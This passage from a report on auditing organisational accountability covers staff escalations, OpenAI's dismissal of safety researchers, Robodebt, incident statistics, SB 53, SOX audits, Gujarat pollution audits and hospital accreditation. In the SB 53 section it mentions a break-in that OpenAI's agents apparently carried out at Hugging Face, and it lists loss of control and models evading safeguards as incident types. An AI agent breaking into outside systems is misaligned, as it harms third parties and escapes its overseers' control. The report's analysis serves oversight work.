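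The auditor could then ask experienced responders from elsewhere to read the file without knowing what happened next. Because the breach is famous, the auditor would have to disguise the details and mix the file with other cases, including some where letting the test run was the right decision. If eight out of ten responders would also have let it run, the fault probably lies in OpenAI's instructions or in how it shared information. If eight would have stopped it, the auditor has grounds to criticise the decision, unless the panel would have stopped every test it reviewed, which would show only that it is cautious.

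The restart on 7 July needs a separate file because the responders knew by then that somebody or something had compromised an internal service. Readers of that file would have to decide what they wanted explained before allowing the tests to restart.

Auditors should apply the same method to decisions that ended well. A company may let ten risky tests run and be lucky nine times. If it reviews only the test that went badly, it will miss its habit of letting risky tests run. Forward tracing helps because it selects cases by alert rather than by outcome.

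### When few warnings mean silence

Escalation records contain only concerns that somebody raised, or at least signals that somebody recorded. Suppose one company has ten serious safety problems in a year and staff escalate 80 percent of them, while another has 40 and staff escalate 10 percent. The first company's log will contain eight escalations and the second's four. A reader who takes a short log as a good sign would prefer the second company, even though it has four times as many problems.

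Auditors can get some idea of whether staff are withholding concerns by surveying them anonymously. The survey should ask about behaviour rather than feelings, for example whether the person had a concern about a release in the past year that they did not raise, and why. If nine employees answer yes and the escalation log contains four concerns from staff, the company has a problem with staff staying silent. The survey count is a minimum, since some people won't trust the survey either. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a safety team of five, where a manager may recognise the complaint, so an outside organisation should run the survey and report results only for larger groups.

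Employees who have left can speak more freely, but they may be bitter or bound by an agreement not to criticise the company. They also know their own reasons better than other people's. Fortune (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, about a series of resignations by researchers who worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems. He suspected that they all believed OpenAI was unprepared for the technology it was close to building, but he could not speak for all of them. An auditor should therefore interview each leaver separately and soon after they go, then look for records of any concern they describe. Exit interviews run by the employer are less useful, because the interviewer may work for the manager who ignored the warning.

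Reporting channels need testing as well. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, and to let them do so anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" in response, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

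Having a hotline is weak evidence that staff trust it. It is more useful to know whom the hotline reports to. In a letter to OpenAI, members of the U.S. Senate asked this about the company's whistleblower channels. Staff are unlikely to make many complaints about releases if the hotline reports to the executive who approves them. The auditor can also call the hotline, as the New York Comptroller's staff did with the city's, and track who hears about the call and how long that takes.

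Legal protection for whistleblowers affects how much staff will risk to raise a concern. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on serious risks and report them. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send updates to the person who used it. An auditor can check whether the developer sent those updates. To check for retaliation, the auditor could compare the later pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of colleagues who did similar work and raised none. There will usually be too few cases for statistics, so the auditor will have to examine each one.

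### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 a public dispute over retaliation broke out at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

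OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's 9 October statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details.

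The researchers give a different account. Korbak reports being told orally, not in writing, that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job". Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email, but says that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting work and that its IT department never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

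On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies concerned with safety. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Their argument about fear rests largely on uncertainty. If behaviour that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, they argued, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed.

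Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential material or the staff involved. An auditor with access could settle much of this. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated record. For Korbak, the auditor would compare the messages to METR with the terms of METR's engagement and any instructions about what staff could share. The auditor would also need the policy in force when each person acted, and would check how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same thing. If others had shared similar material without punishment, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.

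The letter is also an escalation, addressed to bodies with some responsibility for safety at OpenAI. An auditor could follow it like any other, by finding out when each body discussed the letter, what it decided and whether it explained its decision to the researchers.

Even if OpenAI was entirely right about the violations, the dismissals could have frightened other employees and left its safety team less willing to raise concerns, particularly if staff don't know which conduct counted as a violation. An auditor could test this by comparing the number of concerns employees raised in the months before and after 1 October with the number of automatic alerts over the same period. If alerts held steady while concerns from staff fell by half, fear would be a more likely explanation than greater safety. Because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July, the auditor would have to count only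 the kinds of alert that the older software could also have produced.

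## What can incidents, complaints and other outcomes show over time?

Incidents, complaints and other outcomes give an auditor a check on the organisation's other records. For example, a hospital can complain about a wrong dose even if employees were too afraid to escalate the problem. Over several years, outcomes can also show whether managers learn from failures. They are easy to misread, though, because an organisation can count only what it notices and because luck affects the totals.

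### What an auditor can count

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Events that caused harm | Staff may miss them or file them as something else |
| Near misses | Events that could have caused harm but did not | A high count may mean that staff report well |
| Complaints | Objections from customers and people affected | People who don't know a system made a mistake won't complain |
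| Successful appeals | Decisions that a reviewer or tribunal overturned | Most people never appeal |
| Reversals | Decisions that the organisation undid itself | It may quietly settle only the embarrassing cases |
| Time to repair | Days from the first report to a repair that somebody has checked | Averages often leave out faults that are still open |
| Recurrence | Faults that came back after a repair | Staff may log the same fault under a new name |

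An organisation can make its average repair time look better by leaving out faults that are still open. Suppose the drug-dose company received ten fault reports and repaired eight of the faults in ten days each, while the other two have been open for 200 days. If the company averages only the finished repairs, it can report ten days. Including the open faults at their current age gives (8 × 10 + 2 × 200)/10, or 48 days, and this average will keep rising until both are repaired.

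Appeals similarly show errors only in the cases people contest. If a bank's model refuses 10,000 loans, 100 applicants appeal and 60 win, the bank was wrong in 60 percent of the appealed cases, but the error rate among the other 9,900 refusals is unknown. Those applicants may have had no case, or they may not have known that they could appeal. An auditor can estimate the rate by having a qualified person decide a random sample of the 9,900 afresh.

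### Why recurrence matters more than a count

A raw count of incidents depends heavily on how much people use a system and how hard its task is. A careful company with a million users may have more incidents than a careless one with a thousand. A recurring fault is better evidence about accountability, because the organisation already knew about it and had a chance to deal with it. In June, the drug-dose company withdrew a version over wrong doses for children, and the same fault came back in September. An auditor could then ask its managers what they had changed since June and who had checked the change.

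When a fault returns after a repair, the reason affects how much blame the company deserves. Its engineers may have fixed only the examples that hospitals complained about, or the repair may have worked until somebody restored an older configuration or a supplier changed the underlying model. Some faults in AI systems are also hard to remove, and a well-run company may need several attempts. In that case, the auditor should compare how the company responded to each failure. A company that broadened its tests after the second failure is in a better position than one that repeated its first repair.

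The auditor also has to decide what counts as the same fault. A company that logs wrong doses of ibuprofen and wrong doses of paracetamol as separate problems will record few recurrences. Grouping faults by cause avoids this, but requires investigating each one.

### A year without a serious incident

Organisations like to cite a clean year as proof of safety. Suppose serious incidents happen independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). Setting this to 5 percent gives

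λ = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about three serious incidents a year. Auditors use the same reasoning for a clean sample of decisions. After *T* clean years the bound is about 3/*T* a year, so it falls to one a year after three clean years and one a decade after 30. Developers rarely leave an AI system unchanged for that long.

The bound also assumes that the organisation notices every incident. If it notices only one in ten, the bound on the true rate is 30 a year.

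Near misses can help because there are more of them. Suppose hospital pharmacists caught 90 of the assistant's wrong doses before patients received them, and earlier checks suggest that pharmacists catch nine in ten. Then about ten more probably reached patients, even if no hospital has complained.

### Why the company with more reports may be safer

Incident counts can mislead in the same way as short escalation logs. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year and detects 60 percent of them, so it reports 12. Another has 30 incidents, detects 10 percent and reports three, so it looks safer.

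An auditor can estimate what share of incidents a company detects by searching for incidents separately, for example in customers' emails or a random sample of the system's logs. If the auditor finds ten incidents and six are already on the company's list, the company is probably detecting about 60 percent. An estimate from ten incidents is rough, and it will be too high if the auditor's search finds the same obvious incidents as the company and misses the same subtle ones.

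If the second company improved its monitoring enough to detect half of its incidents, its reported total would rise from three to 15 without anyone being less safe. A board with a target of fewer than five incidents would treat this as a failure. Managers whose bonuses depend on the target have a reason to leave the monitoring as it was, or to reclassify incidents as user errors. One warning sign of this is a fall in reported minor incidents while severe ones hold steady, since severe incidents are harder to hide.

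Incidents can also fall by chance. Suppose a company has four incidents one year and one the next. If the underlying rate had not changed, and each of the five incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, the chance of one or none in the second year would still be about 19 percent.

Comparisons between years also fail when the system or its use has changed. If complaints rise from 10 to 15 while the number of answers rises from 100,000 to 300,000, the complaint rate has halved. A new version may also have replaced the old one, so the auditor should rerun the questions that caused past incidents on the current version rather than assume that a quiet period means someone fixed the faults.

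Some harms take years to surface, and the organisation may never learn of others, such as bias in a hiring tool. To find these harms, an auditor has to ask the people affected, or the doctors, advice centres and unions they turn to.

### What Australian officials knew about Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated programme for recovering welfare money that the Australian government believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it from 2015, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security law. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it is a well-documented case of officials seeing an automated system produce bad outcomes and keeping it running.

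The calculation was called income averaging. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Dividing A$13,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500, so the student seemed to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for six months. DHS asked people in this position to prove they hadn't, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

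The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, reconstructed who knew what. The *Summary of the report* from the Attorney-General's Department describes the main warnings and what officials did about them.

| Date | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a DHS analysis, just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | DHS pressed on, and its staff removed references to averaging from a paper for Cabinet |
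| May–June 2015 | In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond when DHS contacted them | A written brief on the results did not go to the head of DHS |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt | DHS launched the online system that July. Taylor wrote to the head of DHS in January 2017, who did not engage with the concerns |
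| December 2016 to early 2017 | Complaints and public criticism surged | DHS made the system easier to use and added a manual step, but kept averaging |
| February–March 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the legal basis | DSS withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | DHS did not appeal, and carried on averaging |
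| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found averaging impermissible | DSS paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law | DHS's successor agency told its minister on 29 October, and the government stopped relying solely on averaging in November |

Carney's ruling was one of many. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. An auditor couldn't calculate an error rate from these numbers, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people with debts. But Carney had rejected a method that DHS had also used for a great many other people, so his ruling was a reason to check all their debts.

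DHS instead treated the rulings as problems with individual cases. It corrected those cases only as far as was convenient and kept creating debts the same way. An auditor could have counted each later ruling against averaging as a recurrence.

DHS considered itself entitled to continue averaging while tribunal members disagreed about it. But the Royal Commission found that the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. DHS could have tested whether averaging was lawful by appealing to the tribunal's second tier, which would usually have led to a published ruling, whereas first-tier decisions were private. Its lawyers had found no error of law in Carney's decision. In May 2018 a recommendation against challenging another decision warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".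 The summary records that DSS discontinued an appeal in that case.

The manager in charge of appeals had not read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes testimony in which the manager said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, though the staff had other work. Nobody had to read all 13,000 to find this one, because by 18 May 2017 the same manager had sent DHS's chief counsel a set of case summaries that included it.

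DHS also publicly reported that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 percent error rate. The 80 percent figure did not measure accuracy, because it counted every letter that ended in a debt, even if the debt was wrong. DHS could have checked accuracy by recalculating a random sample of debts from payslips, much as it had done in 2014.

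The Ombudsman was the closest thing to an outside auditor. In April 2017 it reported that the system was operating lawfully, relying heavily on an assurance that the head of DSS had given without checking it. Both departments then cited the report in their defence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that a DHS official had intentionally misled DSS in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

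The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent at the beginning of 2017. By the end of that March, the two departments held between them the 2014 advice, the 2014 analysis, Taylor's warnings, many complaints and Carney's ruling. It may be that no single official had seen all of this evidence, and the departments were reluctant to share legal advice with each other. An auditor with access to both departments' records could have assembled it 32 months before averaging stopped.

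Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to The Adviser's *47,540 Robodebt victims set to share in record $475m settlement*. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion but incurred a net cost of about A$565 million. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths. The agency could not say how many, and the Royal Commission accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather.

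The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that both departments set up systems to alert senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The bill to replace the tribunal required its successor to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and the successor's president to tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, a judge, thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle.

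### How banks compare predictions with results

Robodebt had no routine for comparing its debts with people's real incomes. American bank regulators encourage banks to make this kind of comparison for their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance describes "outcomes analysis" as comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. If the errors are large or keep exceeding the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

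Suppose a model predicts that 2 percent of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects 200 defaults and gets 260. If the model were right and defaults were independent, the total would usually fall between about 173 and 227, so under independence, 260 defaults would mean the model is probably wrong. But defaults are not fully independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once, and the bank would have to check for that before concluding that the model is at fault.

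A correct total can also hide errors. If 5,000 of the borrowers were new customers and had 150 defaults, while the other 5,000 were long-standing customers and had 50, the total would still be 200. But the model would have underestimated the risk of lending to new customers and overestimated the risk of lending to long-standing ones, whom the bank may have charged too much as a result. Banks also can't learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, unless they lend to a few applicants they would normally refuse as a test.

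Outcomes analysis mainly provides evidence about the model. An auditor can also use it to assess accountability by examining how the bank responded to a bad result. The auditor would want to know when the errors first exceeded the bank's limit, who heard about it, and whether they changed the model or raised the limit. The regulators look for "effective challenge", meaning review by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed.

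The guidance has large gaps. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, such as chatbots and systems that carry out tasks on their own, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, so a bank that used a calculation like Robodebt's could treat it as outside the guidance.

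### What California's incident law leaves out

California's SB 53, which makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control of a model, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

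The thresholds are high. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, written before the bill became law, describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would not count as loss of control unless somebody was hurt, though the developer might have to report it as an evasion of safeguards. Mayer Brown (2025) notes other exclusions from catastrophic risk, including harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

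The drug-dose assistant could give hundreds of children slightly wrong doses without triggering a report. Most near misses would not have to be reported either, and the law does not cover employers or banks that merely use AI. If developers had to report every wrong answer, officials would receive more reports than they could read, and the serious ones would be harder to find. But with such a high reporting threshold, officials miss smaller failures that could have served as warnings.

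The deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have little to report and still be on time. The law partly makes up for this by also letting members of the public report incidents, though they are unlikely to know about incidents inside a developer's own systems.

A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it. It doesn't have to give the cause or the repair. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Outsiders will get anonymised annual summaries, which the state must begin issuing by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If similar incidents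 appear in successive summaries, readers won't be able to tell whether two developers had one each or one developer failed to repair the first. State officials can compare the original reports, but they would have to ask the developer what it repaired in between.

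## How well have audits of organisations worked in other fields?

Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), argued that an audit can end up checking an organisation's system of checks instead of its conduct. Since the early 1980s, auditing had spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. An auditor can't watch every operation or lesson, so the organisation sets up controls and keeps records of them, and the auditor examines those instead. Staff then work to leave a trail that an auditor can follow. At the drug-dose company, such an auditor might confirm that managers review the sign-off forms every quarter and keep minutes of each review, without checking whether the safety lead could refuse a release.

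If Power is right, readers should learn little from a favourable audit about how an organisation behaves. Researchers can test this by comparing audits with a second source of information about the conduct, such as a later correction to the accounts or an independent pollution reading. Power (2019) accepts in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing may add value as well as undermine it, so the evidence could show either effect.

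### Warnings about company accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several accounting scandals. Section 404 requires listed companies to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. In larger companies, an auditor must also examine the controls. A company with a "material weakness", the most serious kind of flaw in these controls, must disclose it so that investors learn of the problem before it causes errors in the accounts.

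Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, checked how often companies' control reports warned investors of weak controls. They chose companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors and whose controls had been weak when they made the errors. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness in the control reports issued with the original accounts. The others, and their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness fell over time.

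Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed to raise money, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if their auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditors or managers. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people find fewer problems when a finding would harm their own interests.

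The 32.4 percent is not the detection rate for all weaknesses. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. Their method also leaves out cases where the law succeeded, because a company that found and repaired a weakness early may never have needed to restate its accounts.

The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises a follow-up study of 659 companies that restated their accounts. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses before their restatements, and another 314 admitted to weaknesses only when they restated. The 134 companies fared no better than those that had given no warning, and in most respects they fared worse. They were about 6 percent more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class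 action, and 15 to 26 percent more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief within a year. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misreporting, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim that they didn't know about it. An AI developer that enters a danger in its risk register likewise can't claim ignorance later. Developers will learn to record fewer problems if regulators punish them only for the ones they recorded.

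But auditors seem to improve these reports. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied small companies that were exempt from having an auditor examine their controls. From 2007 to 2014 the exemption saved them $388 million in audit fees. But some of the companies misreported their controls, and Ge and colleagues estimate that leaving the weaknesses unrepaired lowered operating performance by $719 million. Share prices were also slow to reflect the hidden problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The delay mostly determined which shareholders bore the fall, so it isn't the same kind of loss as the lower operating performance.

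### Inspecting the auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of listed companies and reports how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, inspectors found this fault in 26 percent of the Big Four accounting firms' inspected audits in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The 2025 rates for two smaller firms were 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton.

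The Big Four's audits may have become much better, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises doubts, because improvement normally slows as a deficiency rate nears zero and this one sped up. KPMG had the worst rate of the four in 2025, at 13 percent, which was still better than any of them had the year before. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the results came from a mostly new board and a reworked inspection programme. Inspectors also choose most audits for their risk rather than at random, so a change in what they consider risky can move the rate by itself. To separate these explanations, the PCAOB could have some of its former inspectors re-examine a random sample of the 2025 audits without knowing the first result.

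Inspectors still find faults in most of the audits of brokerage firms that they choose to inspect. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66 percent of the inspected audits were faulty in 2025, down from more than 75 percent.

Accounts can be correct even if the audit was faulty. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, stresses this in its *PCAOB inspection reports*, noting that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies restate their accounts only if somebody finds an error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find one.

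### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

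Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit and randomly placed about half of them under new arrangements:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
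- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants.

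The old system had almost entirely failed. Auditors reported that 7 percent of the plants broke the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of the plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors must have been making up many of their readings, because if plants had been aiming for the limit and barely meeting it, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

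Audit prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the samples they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while auditing a textile plant properly cost around 40,000.

Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the engineers' readings at these plants were within the limits, but auditors reported a figure about 29 percentage points higher. Under the new arrangements, this gap shrank by 23 points, or roughly 80 percent, though auditors still reported more particulate readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

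Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central fund paid them. Because the same firms behaved differently depending on who hired them, it is hard to attribute the result to more honest auditors joining the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues also measured the plants' emissions about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

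Honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the board was much more likely to penalise them. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times a limit, it did so in over 70 percent.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised when it began. They think the changes depend on one another. If auditors only got a higher fee, for example, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 a plant and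 the benefit at $7,300, and warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they check.

Gujarat adopted random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, the nonprofit that supported the study. A decade later, national rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment of environmental auditors but left fees to future guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by the company itself among the auditors' tasks, which seems to let companies avoid random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. State pollution boards also had 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant, so they may have nobody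 to act on an honest report.

### Certified safety systems and injuries

Workplace safety is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, because certifiers there also audit a management system rather than its results. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They compared their injury records before and after certification with those of similar uncertified workplaces.

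Safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate, so certified suppliers had fewer injuries partly for reasons unconnected with the audit. After certification, injuries and illnesses fell by about another 20 percent relative to the comparison group. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Power, because an audit of a management system was associated with a real improvement in workplace safety.

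The study was not an experiment, so injuries might have fallen without any auditor, because managers who apply for a certificate may have recently decided to take safety seriously. Employers also keep the injury records, and a manager who wants the workplace to look safe can discourage workers from reporting injuries such as a sprained wrist. A board's target can similarly discourage an AI company from recording incidents.

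Randomised evidence exists for government inspections, which, unlike certification, are not voluntary for employers. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. In the inspected group, injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Inspectors could fine employers and order repairs, so the result supports inspection with enforcement powers more than auditing in general.

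### Accredited hospitals and their patients

Accreditors visit hospitals every few years and check them against detailed standards. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation was harmful overall. This count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and the studies that found lower death rates came from only two schemes, in the United States and Denmark.

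The largest test was *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, published by Lam, Figueroa and colleagues in the BMJ in 2018. It used Medicare records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals. Private organisations, most often the Joint Commission, had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state inspectors had examined the other 1,063.

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
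|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other private accreditors.

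The study found that paying for a private accreditor brought patients little or no extra benefit over a state inspection. It had no uninspected hospitals for comparison, because an American hospital must pass one kind of inspection or the other before Medicare will pay it. The study therefore can't show that accreditation doesn't work, although people often cite it as proof of that. The two groups of hospitals also differed in size and location, and the researchers could adjust only for differences recorded in their data.

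Some studies compare hospitals by how fully they met accreditation standards. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a Korean paper, describes Danish research in which patients at hospitals that complied closely were less likely to die within 30 days than those at hospitals that complied poorly, but were no less likely to be readmitted urgently. Detailed grades may therefore contain useful information that is lost when an accreditor publishes only that a hospital passed.

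Another Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found that heart attack and stroke patients were less likely to die within 30 days once their hospitals had gained accreditation. Staffing and the mix of patients had not changed significantly. But treatment may have been improving everywhere, which a comparison of the same hospitals before and after can't rule out. More tellingly, death rates were lower in hospitals that met the standards for patient care. These standards cover areas such as diagnosis, treatment and surgery, so checking them means examining conduct, or something close to it.

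### PwC's assessment of Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms. In its assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

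In December 2015, ten months into that period, The Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz, both from the people who took it and from their friends. Facebook asked those involved to delete the data and accepted their word that they had. It did not tell the affected users, up to 87 million by its own later estimate, until the story broke again in 2018.

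The quiz had gathered most of the data before PwC's review period began, and Facebook had since restricted what apps could collect about users' friends. PwC's favourable view of the controls on new apps may therefore have been correct. But Facebook responded to the 2015 newspaper report well within that period. An auditor who followed the case from that report to the deletion certificates would have found that nobody had independently checked whether the data was deleted.

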